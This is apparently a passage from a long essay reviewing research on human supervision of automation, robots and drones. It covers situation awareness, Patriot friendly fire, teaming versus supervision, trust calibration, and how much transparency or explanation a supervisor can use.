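| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the most consistent result. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Workload ratings also varied a good deal.

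The sharpest change came between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In six experiments that compared the two kinds, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. For the coordinator, software that only marks which heat readings look like people is safer than software that also picks the next sector to search. A likely reason for the drop after a failure is that people who make the choices themselves stay aware of the situation, so they are better prepared to carry on alone.

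The finding about this line is plausible but less secure than a tau of −0.90 suggests. That figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since most of them didn't test what happened when operators took over. Tau also measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large the losses are. Most of the failure results concern how well people performed after the automation had broken down, rather than whether they noticed a subtle mistake while it seemed to be working.

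### Do professionals do better?

The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Professionals working with realistic equipment might cope better. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and their performance during failures didn't get noticeably worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

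Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, which guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, kept working. They think it unsurprising if better support helped a crew handle a faulty valve. They also object that awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that the study may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

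The objection about the valve is a good one if the question is whether people catch the automation's mistakes. But supervisors also have to notice problems around the machine, such as a blocked stairwell, and the nuclear experiment is relevant to those. It suggests that reliable automation doesn't necessarily make trained crews worse at dealing with the plant.

Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits in a complex control setting. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But less variation doesn't necessarily mean that people noticed more failures. Wickens and colleagues consider the effect in complex real-world work an open question.

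### Air-defence crews in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, provides an example from outside a simulator. Its operators can choose between a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode in which they mainly monitor. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the Army Research Laboratory, describes how such systems have turned air-defence operators into supervisors. The Army had good reasons for the change, because modern threats approach too quickly for people to handle everything themselves. In both Gulf wars, Patriot units successfully engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode.

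But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). Hawley puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war. Two incidents would be 18% of about 11 engagements, so the percentage is based on very few events.

Hawley and colleagues attribute the friendly fire to the system's misclassification of aircraft. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the crews were supposed to monitor the engagements and override the system when its logic was wrong, but they trusted the automation uncritically. The article adds that this supervisory role is hard for people to perform adequately.

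Misplaced trust fits this case best of the four mechanisms. Hawley and colleagues also warn of decaying skills and lost awareness. They add that automation gives crew members fewer reasons to talk to each other, so the crew may be out of practice at working together when an emergency requires it.

The Patriot case can't show how much of the harm came from the change of role. There were no similar crews with more control over each engagement for comparison, and CNAS describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Hawley and colleagues' paper is a general introduction for commanders and designers that relies heavily on earlier research from other fields. It explains why the crews may have failed but doesn't measure their vigilance or skill.

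ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on AI weapons, places most of the responsibility on decisions made before a weapon enters service. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by then, so designers, not operators, are responsible for problems such as opaque software. This fits the Patriot fairly well, since a crew can't repair faulty classification software during an attack. But the Army can still change how it trains crews and when it lets them use automatic mode.

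### Drivers and people who watch AI agents

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job to these crews, since they are supposed to watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed. The Uber crash in Tempe shows how dangerous it can be when they don't. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), describes earlier research on ordinary partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, but not all did. Some also found less suitable levels of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Looking away from the road raises the risk of missing a hazard, but the driver may still notice it in time.

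*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary for people who work with software, applies Bainbridge's paper to offices where AI agents do the work and a person watches for mistakes. It argues by analogy, not from an experiment, but the analogy is close in one respect. Bainbridge wrote that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work in a way and at a speed they can follow, even if that's less efficient. An agent that changes hundreds of files in an hour doesn't meet this condition.

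The analogy is weaker because a control-room operator may have only minutes to respond, whereas a person can often hold back an agent's work until there's time to read it. Extra time helps with an out-of-date picture, but not with misplaced trust. A user who has fallen into what Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping could have hours to review the work and still approve a mistake.

### Can better displays and training help?

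Defenders of supervision can blame missed failures on poor equipment and preparation, which designers and employers can improve, but Bainbridge found problems with most of the many improvements she considered. Alarms can draw attention to rare events, but too many flashing lights confuse operators, and somebody still has to notice when an alarm stops working. A display can show the correct value beside the actual one, but operators won't watch it if the control system almost never fails. Making the computer fail more often would give operators more failures to notice, but they would stop trusting it.

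Checking everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer support had this effect because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

Bainbridge suggests automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Otherwise, the response depends on how quickly the failure develops. Operators who have several minutes can work out what is happening and respond themselves, but a failure that takes only seconds needs an automatic response. If no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, she says the plant shouldn't be built.

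Bainbridge suggests preserving operators' skill by letting them control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by giving them practice on a simulator. A very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Hawley and colleagues also recommend regular simulator sessions, and training that covers how reliable a system is and what makes it fail. Operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching them general strategies for extreme situations instead of specific responses.

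The experiments on monitoring hardly test these remedies. Willems and Truitt advised against monitoring without aids to awareness, but they didn't compare controllers with and without such aids. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people by letting them experience a failure of the automation beforehand. The quality of the displays didn't explain why some experiments found a larger penalty than others, but there were too few experiments to rule out a benefit. (Tests designed to compare displays are better evidence on that point.)

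Training also makes supervision more expensive. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely deal with a real problem. An employer who cuts staff by giving each supervisor more machines may have to spend some of the saved hours on practice.

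## Whether teammates outperform supervisors

If people lose track of work they only watch, one remedy is to give them some of it to do, since an operator who shares a job with a machine has a reason to keep up with it. But sharing the work also takes time, and few experiments have tested the same people as both supervisors and teammates.

### Frost's base-defence experiment

In 2019, Elizabeth Frost of the US Air Force Research Laboratory reported the most direct comparison. Operators defended a simulated military base with several unmanned vehicles and a teammate's help. In the "operator-driven" arrangement, the teammate acted only when the operator delegated a task to it. In the "role-driven" arrangement, the operator and teammate each had roles assigned before the mission, and the teammate started its own tasks unprompted. Frost treated the first as supervisory control and the second as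 teaming.

Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, describe the control station, IMPACT. It uses plays, like Miller and Parasuraman's playbook. When an operator calls a play to watch a building from the air, the software recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, plots a route around no-fly zones, and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late. The station's designers built it for one person, so Frost's team added a display called the Task Manager, which lists the mission's tasks by priority and marks whether each belongs to the operator, the teammate or both.

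The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, meaning that it varied three things with two versions of each:

- *Team structure.* Every participant worked under both the operator-driven and the role-driven arrangement.
- *Mission complexity.* Every participant did missions at both levels.
- *Teammate.* Twelve participants worked with a person and the other 12 with an autonomous teammate.

Each of the 24 participants completed four 30-minute trials, for a total of 96, half under each team structure. Because the same people worked under both structures, differences in their skill can't explain the result. The comparison between human and autonomous teammates is weaker because it depends on two separate groups of 12.

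Teams performed better on every measure with the role-driven structure, and operators had a lower workload. Performance didn't differ between the two kinds of teammate, but people who worked with a human communicated more and rated their teammate as more trustworthy and reliable.

### Was it the teamwork or the head start?

Frost found that preassigned roles worked better than delegating every task, but the result doesn't show why. The role-driven teammate shared responsibility for the mission, but it also didn't have to wait for orders, which could explain the whole gain.

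Suppose the rescue coordinator has to hand 12 tasks to a teammate during a half-hour search, and takes 40 seconds on average to notice each task and 20 seconds to assign it. These numbers are illustrative.

teammate's waiting time = 12 × (40 + 20) = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes

coordinator's time spent assigning = 12 × 20 = 240 seconds, or 4 minutes

A teammate that starts by itself saves all of this, even if it never adjusts to the coordinator. Tasks get done sooner and the coordinator has less to do, as Frost found. This also fits Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, where most of the drones' waiting time came from problems the operator hadn't noticed.

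The role-driven structure may even have involved less interdependence than the operator-driven one. When the operator must assign every task, the teammate depends on the operator at every step. When each has its own roles and vehicles, they can work side by side for long stretches, which is closer to pooled interdependence, the weakest kind. (They could still trade parts of tasks through the Task Manager, so the roles weren't completely separate.)

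Supervisors also don't usually have to delegate tasks one at a time. In Sheridan's account, they plan and teach first, and the machine then carries on by itself. Before the search, a coordinator could tell a robot to investigate every heat source on the third floor without asking. A standing order like this is still supervision, but it works much like a preassigned role. Frost's operator-driven condition was therefore an unusually hands-on form of supervision, and the experiment may have compared slow and fast delegation.

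The results for human teammates also suggest that mutual adjustment didn't produce the gain. If it had, one might expect the pairs that communicated more to do better, but they didn't. This evidence is weak, because a comparison of small groups can miss a real difference and an autonomous teammate may have had other strengths that made up for communicating less.

A third condition would help to explain the role-driven structure's gain. The supervisor would give standing orders before the mission, and the teammate would start tasks by itself but couldn't trade them or suggest changes. If that worked as well as the role-driven structure, the gain would come from initiative, and if it did worse, some of the gain would come from the exchanges between the partners. Under either explanation, Frost's result gives designers a reason not to make a machine wait for orders that its operator could have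 given in advance.

### Trust in a partner that makes a mistake

Teaming could also help in a less direct way. People who work closely with a machine may learn sooner how far to trust it. Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, tested this with 80 people who searched a simulated disaster area with a virtual agent called RescueBot. Each person worked under one of four arrangements:

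- *Complete independence.* Either partner could remove any obstacle and rescue any victim alone.
- *Complementary independence.* RescueBot removed the obstacles and the person rescued the victims.
- *Optional interdependence.* Either could work alone, but they were four times faster together.
- *Required interdependence.* They had to do everything together.

Extreme rain fell three times during the ten-minute task. Anyone who didn't shelter lost ten points and couldn't move until it stopped. RescueBot gave advice before each downpour. The first time, it correctly advised taking shelter. The second time, it wrongly predicted light rain and told people to carry on, then apologised and explained the error. The third time, it was right again. Its advice had therefore been correct 100%, 50% and 67% of the time after the first, second and third downpours.

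The table shows how much people trusted it at each point, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how closely their trust followed this record of accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust always rose and fell with accuracy.

| Arrangement | Trust after 1st advice (right) | After 2nd (wrong) | After 3rd (right) | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
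| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust followed RescueBot's accuracy most closely in the two groups that could act jointly. These were also the only groups whose trust stayed significantly below its starting point after the third piece of advice. Verhagen and colleagues see this as more accurate calibration, since RescueBot's record hadn't fully recovered either.

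Joint work may instead have made people react more strongly to the same mistake. Trust fell by more than one point in both joint groups, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 in the others. Everyone saw the same single mistake, so it is hard to tell a stronger reaction from better judgement. The joint groups also didn't end up especially distrustful. People who had to do everything together finished with slightly more trust than either independent group, and the four groups didn't differ significantly at any single time point.

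The change in trust also didn't carry over into what people did, so any gain in the accuracy of their trust was of little use. By the end, each group had responded appropriately to about 60% of the advice, following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong.

Verhagen and colleagues didn't compare how many victims the four groups rescued. The comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the game's rules made joint work faster in one condition. In another simulated rescue experiment, with 72 participants, high interdependence lowered performance.

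### Helping the supervisor instead

A machine can help a supervisor watch for failures while the person keeps all the decisions, so a supervisor who misses failures doesn't necessarily need a new role. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) tried this at NASA in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*. Ten licensed drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that mapped a wildfire, with and without an automated assistant. In one scenario, a drone's battery began to drain too fast, and in the other, the weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

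The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever the score changed. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play, such as sending a drone back to base. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons, then accept the play, change it or choose another. Without the assistant, pilots had the same plays but had to spot problems themselves.

| Pilots who responded (of 10) | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
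|---|---|---|
| Battery draining | 2 | 10 |
| Poor visibility | 5 | 10 |

Most of the pilots who didn't respond to the battery problem hadn't noticed it. Their group's catch rate of two in ten is below the 25% at which checking a robot's room reports broke even in the earlier example, even though these were trained pilots with only four drones to watch.

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance, but the battery counts suggest one. Eight pilots responded only when they had the assistant, and none responded only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, each of those eight would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all eight going the same way is

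2 × 0.5⁸ = 0.008, or about 1 in 130

The same calculation for the five pilots who differed on the weather gives about 1 in 16, which is weaker evidence.

After each trial, pilots rated their workload, situation awareness and trust almost the same with the assistant as without it. Awareness averaged 27.3 out of 46 with the assistant and 27.4 without it. One would expect this if pilots didn't know what they had missed, as with the air traffic controllers who rated their awareness as highly when monitoring as when controlling. Ratings are therefore a poor way to decide whether a supervisor needs help.

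The assistant monitored, warned and advised but carried out no part of the mission, so the pilot remained a supervisor despite the word "teaming" in the paper's title. The researchers scripted its messages to fit the events, and nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations in both scenarios. It's therefore unclear how they would have coped with a bad recommendation.

### How much of the decision to share

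*Teammates Instead of Tools* does include mistakes by the machine. Participants monitored four drones that looked for soldiers. Their share of the classifying ranged from all of it (manual) to optional corrections (veto). In each five-minute mission, the drones missed two targets. In the three conditions where the drones also classified targets, they misclassified two. The table gives the results for the 41 people in the analysis.

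| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose the wrong convoy route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People did best overall in the consent condition, where the drone filled in an answer and the person confirmed or changed it. The advice condition gave people the same information but had them make the selection themselves, and it was no better than the manual condition for accuracy, workload or stress. Several participants said they still had to check each picture.

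Participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected as the drones' autonomy increased, and the most under veto. Under veto they also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed, although they had the most time to look. Veto still scored almost as well as consent overall because the drones were right about most targets.

A rough calculation shows how much the person added. With 26 targets, two missed and two mislabelled, drones left completely alone would get 22 right, or 85%. People who did all the classifying themselves got 84%. The consent arrangement reached 89%, so the combination beat both, but by only about one target per mission. (This assumes that the score counted all 26 targets.)

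The route choices are too few to rank the conditions. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust scores or number of manual pictures were far from the average. Excluding them could have affected the finding that trust didn't differ significantly between conditions, since people with extreme trust or distrust may respond most to a change in autonomy.

Despite the paper's title, the operator in the consent condition is still a supervisor, working with a human-in-the-loop system. Participants rated their coordination with the drones almost the same in every condition, between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 4, and 10% to 20% of them skipped the question. The researchers suggest that the drones may still have felt more like tools than teammates. So the experiment better supports keeping a supervisor regularly involved in a small part of each decision than the claim that teammates outperform supervisors.

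### When the combination beats its better half

NASA's experiment and the four-drone experiment both compared people who had more help with people who had less. A harder test is whether a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

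On average, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They outperformed people working without AI, so the AI usually helped the person, but often not enough to justify keeping the person in the decision. The losses came from tasks where people made decisions, such as judging whether a review was genuine. Results were significantly better on tasks where people created something, such as text or a picture, but only about a tenth of the comparisons were of this kind.

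The effect of combining people with AI also depended on who was better alone, with gains across the experiments when the person was better and losses when the AI was. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 90%. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

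This is now partly out of date because AI systems have improved greatly since 2023. If the pattern still holds, better AI makes a loss more likely when the person has the final say but no special knowledge, which fits Bainbridge's objection to human monitors.

The meta-analysis is less informative about teaming. In nearly all of the experiments, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision, which is closer to a supervisor approving recommendations than to two partners adjusting to each other. The meta-analysis also compared human-AI combinations with people or AI alone, not teammates with supervisors. That comparison can't be made for tasks that neither can do alone, such as a rubble search in which only the robot fits through the gap and only the person can treat the victim.

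### When sharing the work pays

If either party could do the job, the operator saves time by sharing it when

time the partner saves the operator > time spent coordinating + time spent correcting mistakes

Suppose a robot handles 20 rooms that would each take the coordinator a minute, which saves 1,200 seconds. If the rooms are on a separate floor, the robot and coordinator might need to exchange information for only 10 seconds per room. Correcting each of two mistakes takes another 120 seconds.

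20 × 10 + 2 × 120 = 440 seconds

The coordinator saves 760 seconds. But if each room's search depends on what a crew has just found next door, and each exchange takes 50 seconds, the time spent rises to 1,240 seconds and the coordinator would have been quicker alone. The exchange can still be worthwhile if it leads them to a victim neither would have found separately, as with the tapping behind the wall. For that, the partners need different skills or information, because two parties who would make the same mistake gain little by consulting each other.

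Displays can make it easier to coordinate. Participants in Frost's experiment rated the Task Manager between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 for its appearance, icons, priorities and clarity about what to do next. But they had to open a task to see how far along it was, and they couldn't tell at a glance who was doing what. Frost and colleagues therefore redesigned it, with a progress bar under each task and a column for each teammate. Participants disagreed about whether the display should always show a teammate's tasks, though they all wanted to be able to look those tasks up. The new version hides the teammates' columns until the operator asks for them.

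Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) point out that a team whose members each have a clear function has less to coordinate, but can't easily shift work when one member is unexpectedly overloaded. Giving every member the resources for all kinds of task suits uncertain conditions better. *Engineering Shared Leadership for Human and Autonomy Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, makes the related argument that fixed hierarchies prevent teams of people and machines from adapting when conditions change.

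Preassigned roles like Frost's therefore suit work whose parts stay separate for most of the mission. At the apartment block, giving each robot its own floor works well until a stairwell collapses and leaves one robot with nothing to search and another with two floors. The coordinator then has to reassign them, which takes up some of the time the fixed roles saved.

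## How much explanation a supervisor can use

When a stairwell collapses and the coordinator has to reassign four robots, each robot could report where it is, what it plans to do, why, and how sure it is. One person can't read all of that at once. How much of it helps depends on what the supervisor is trying to decide, which is usually whether to look at a robot, trust it, or intervene.

### What a supervisor has to decide

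*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles, describes theories of monitoring in which people look where they expect to find the most valuable information. They will therefore rarely look at a robot that has never gone wrong. To choose where to look, the coordinator needs a little information about every robot, such as its position, its current task and whether it has departed from the plan.

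Deciding whether to trust a robot takes more information about that one robot. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army, sort the possible results roughly like this:

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

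A good display should help a supervisor use the machine's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. It shouldn't always increase trust, because a supervisor who sees more of an unreliable machine ought to trust it less.

Chen and colleagues also count a fifth result, in which the supervisor overrides bad advice but chooses a wrong alternative. Before intervening, the coordinator therefore needs to know what will happen if nobody acts, how much time is left and what else the robot could do.

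### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues proposed a model that sorts information about an agent into three levels, based on the three levels of situation awareness. For one of the coordinator's robots, they might look like this:

- *Level 1, current actions and plans.* Robot 2 is going to the boiler room to search it.
- *Level 2, reasoning.* It detected heat and tapping there. The main corridor is flooded, so it is taking the service passage.
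- *Level 3, projections and uncertainty.* It should arrive in four minutes with a third of its battery left, but standing water may slow it down.

The model calls all three levels transparency, although level 2 is explanation.

The levels of a display depend on each other less than the levels of situation awareness do, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. If robot 2 will reach the boiler room with an empty battery, the coordinator can stop it without knowing why it chose that room.

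### What reasons and uncertainty add

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants gave orders to several kinds of simulated unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice.

Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed level 1 only, the second added reasons, and the third added projections and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's advice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants therefore had to check the plan against that information, as real supervisors often do.

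The National Academies report quotes how much each addition improved people's decisions:

| Added to the display | Correct use of the agent | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Reasons helped people to accept good advice and reject bad advice about equally. Uncertainty information mainly helped them to reject bad advice. If the figures are percentage points, the extra correct decisions in a set of eight missions (five with good advice, three with bad) would be

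- reasons: 5 × 0.11 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.91
- uncertainty: 5 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.14 = 0.52

About four-fifths of the benefit of uncertainty information (0.42 of the 0.52) came from the three missions with bad advice. A machine that is seldom wrong offers few such chances, but each can be valuable. In the earlier example, a robot wrongly reported a room as empty 2% of the time and a missed victim cost 1,000 units. Catching 14 percentage points more of those errors would be worth 0.02 × 0.14 × 1,000 = 2.8 units per report. That justifies a short note about uncertainty but not a long one. (People may also read less carefully when errors are that rare, which would reduce the gain.)

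Mercado and colleagues found that trust and perceived usability also rose with each level, while workload and response time didn't. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later experiment that repeated the test with a slightly different display and separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again made the best decisions when the screen showed everything, and their workload didn't rise, but they took longer to respond. The paper suggests that they spent the extra time reading.

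The model as a whole has less support than these two experiments suggest. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that researchers have assigned different content to the same level in different displays. They also call for a comparison with a baseline display and note that Mercado and colleagues didn't report on situation awareness. The experiments' figures are therefore better evidence about particular pieces of information than about the levels.

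### When more information stops helping

Two experiments with RoboLeader, the agent that proposes route changes for a convoy, show that giving a reason for a change can help, but adding one more detail can undo the benefit. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes three versions of the agent's messages. The first only announced the change, the second added a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and the third also said how old the report was, such as one hour.

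In the first experiment, people knew about their original route but not the proposed one. Those who received the reason alone chose better routes and were less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. When people also received the age of the report, they did about as badly as those who received no reason, but they reported more trust in the agent.

The age of a fog report is relevant, but the supervisor has to work out what it means. After an hour, the fog may have cleared or thickened. If the agent had grounds to say that the fog has probably cleared, that message would be easier to use.

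In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons did not help them overall. The reasons seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency. A supervisor who can already see the relevant facts may gain little from having the machine repeat them.

Confidence ratings can also help less than expected. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they chose between two vehicles. A program recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's speed, fuel use and risk of discovery. About half the students also saw a confidence rating for the recommendation, either "highly" confident (90% sure) or "somewhat" confident (60% sure).

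Showing the calculations helped students accept good advice and decide faster, with a lower workload. But they rejected bad advice no more often than before, even though the program's mistakes were visible in the display. For example, a missing rain symbol meant the program had ignored the rain. The students also became more inclined to agree with the program in general.

The confidence rating had no overall benefit. When the rating was only moderate, students rejected more of the program's advice, both good and bad. Uncertainty information did help in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but that display could identify what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The rating gave only an overall level of doubt, so students didn't know what to check.

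A confidence rating alone is useful when it falls low enough to change the decision. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better to accept than to reject, unless the person can check it. In an earlier experiment on aircraft icing, pilots who were given confidence ratings relied less on wrong advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. Some did, so they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right.

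### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Much of this evidence comes from students making one decision at a time. A broader review by Wickens and others covered 15 studies of transparency and, according to a National Academies committee, found significant support for the idea that transparency counters the out-of-the-loop problem. But the committee found that transparency studies varied widely in the information they displayed, so it couldn't tell which kinds were most valuable to show in real time.

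Studies of professional operators have had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The first two made small, local pieces of automation visible, such as controllers, automatic protections, and interlocks (which block an action until conditions are safe). Crews performed better with this information. In the third, automation took over whole procedures and its own displays showed what it was doing, but crews did not perform better.

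One possible reason is that a local device needs little explanation. If a pump won't start because a valve is closed, a single symbol can show why. Automation that carries out a procedure produces a sequence of steps, and following them can become a task in itself. Whatever the reason, the third experiment is closer to supervising a robot, so designers have reason to be cautious about adding commentary on everything a robot does.

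Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 control-room experiment as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main work. But they warn against hiding automation too, using the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Faulty sensors wrongly activated this software before two fatal crashes. The pilots' manual and conversion training had not covered it, and nothing in the cockpit showed pilots what it was doing.

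By contrast, electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without giving drivers an explanation, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers don't normally have to take over from it. The 737 MAX pilots were supposed to correct their system if it failed, so they needed to know at least that it existed and when it was active.

### What reading costs

Time spent on one robot's reasons is time away from the others. In the earlier fan-out example, the coordinator could leave each robot for 180 seconds and then had to help it for 30, which gave a best case of seven robots. If reading reasons adds 10 seconds to each interaction, the result is

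fan-out = 180 / (30 + 10) + 1 = 5.5

In practice that means five robots instead of seven. If there is also an average wait of 30 seconds, capacity falls from 4 to 180 / (40 + 30) + 1 = 3.6, so the coordinator at the apartment block could no longer manage all four robots.

The coordinator doesn't have to read the reasons every time. Reading them in one interaction out of five adds an average of 2 seconds to each, and capacity falls only to 180 / 32 + 1 = 6.6. It is therefore important to choose the right interactions.

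Reasons can also save time if the supervisor would otherwise have to look for the same information. Students in the 2024 experiment decided faster with the calculations on screen. If a clear explanation cut the coordinator's interactions from 30 seconds to 25, fan-out would rise to 8.2. The extra 10 seconds is therefore an assumption to test with the actual display. The test should include several vehicles that need help at once, because the students had no other vehicles waiting while they read.

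### Explaining a swarm of drones

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied supervisors who had to follow four search drones at once on a map with live video beside it. The drones changed their own behaviour in response to events, for example by flying lower and slower in mist or following a person they had detected.

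In an early version, 83% of 26 students couldn't understand or check all the events happening at once. The researchers then moved a short note, such as the detection of mist and the drone's response, next to each drone on the map. A larger box with video frames and details of the flight change appeared only when a drone's confidence was low.

They tested this design with 78 online workers, who each watched one of five mission videos lasting about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. When two events happened together, 64% of the workers given short notes understood both, compared with 48% of those given detailed explanations. Since the workers were spread over five videos, this difference comes from only a few people. Median workload scores were almost the same, at 86 and 84.5, so the extra detail may have harmed understanding without making the task feel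 harder.

In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Workers answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly in this case, compared with 62.5% when a drone had correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced people also believed the drone had found a person.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made over-reliance worse. People in their study did accept false explanations, but every version of the display included an explanation, so we can't tell whether they would have been less trusting without one. The events in the videos also differed, so part of the gap in scores may be because some questions were harder.

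The mistaken drone had high confidence, so the display omitted the detailed box with the video frames. This is a weakness in the design, because showing evidence only when confidence is low won't help people catch high-confidence errors. People could still watch the live video, and most did when there was only one event. When there were two, only about 20% of the workers reported checking the video from both drones.

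The most successful message was a request for a specific action. When a drone's command to return to base failed, a blinking controller icon appeared with a short text request for manual control to prevent a crash. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. They only watched recordings, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have done so in time.

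Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average. They would prioritize actions that could endanger the mission, and help supervisors check doubtful claims against the video instead of showing only a confidence score. A picture of the supposed victim would probably help the coordinator more than the score.

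### Live displays or briefings

Some researchers think supervisors should get most of their explanations outside live operation. The National Academies report describes a dispute over this, in which one side expects live displays to become more important with systems that learn. Such a system can change after the operator has trained with it, which makes the operator's mental model out of date. Only the display can then show what the system is currently doing.

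By contrast, Miller, who helped develop the playbook idea, argues that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to review and evaluate an AI system as it works. He concludes that transparency must come beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and reviews.

A recent experiment supports explaining part of how a decision aid works in advance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people use an imperfect aid to avoid ship collisions in a simplified task. When the instructions before the task described which features the aid considered, people followed its advice more and performed better. They could learn this once instead of reading it with every recommendation.

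General rules also suit a briefing because they stay the same from one decision to the next. In *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), 40 people supervised a simulated firefighting robot. Half saw how the facts of each case affected its decisions, and half saw general rules about when it would hand decisions over. The two groups didn't differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. With 20 people in each, the study could easily have missed a difference, but it gives no reason to keep the rules on screen throughout a mission.

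A briefing can't cover what nobody knows yet, such as which corridor will flood. It also goes out of date if an update changes how the system makes decisions. The National Academies committee calls for research on quick ways to show people how and when a system's behaviour has changed, perhaps by comparing the new behaviour with what they already understood. A short list of changes before each shift would answer part of the objection to Miller's approach, but not if the system keeps learning during the mission.

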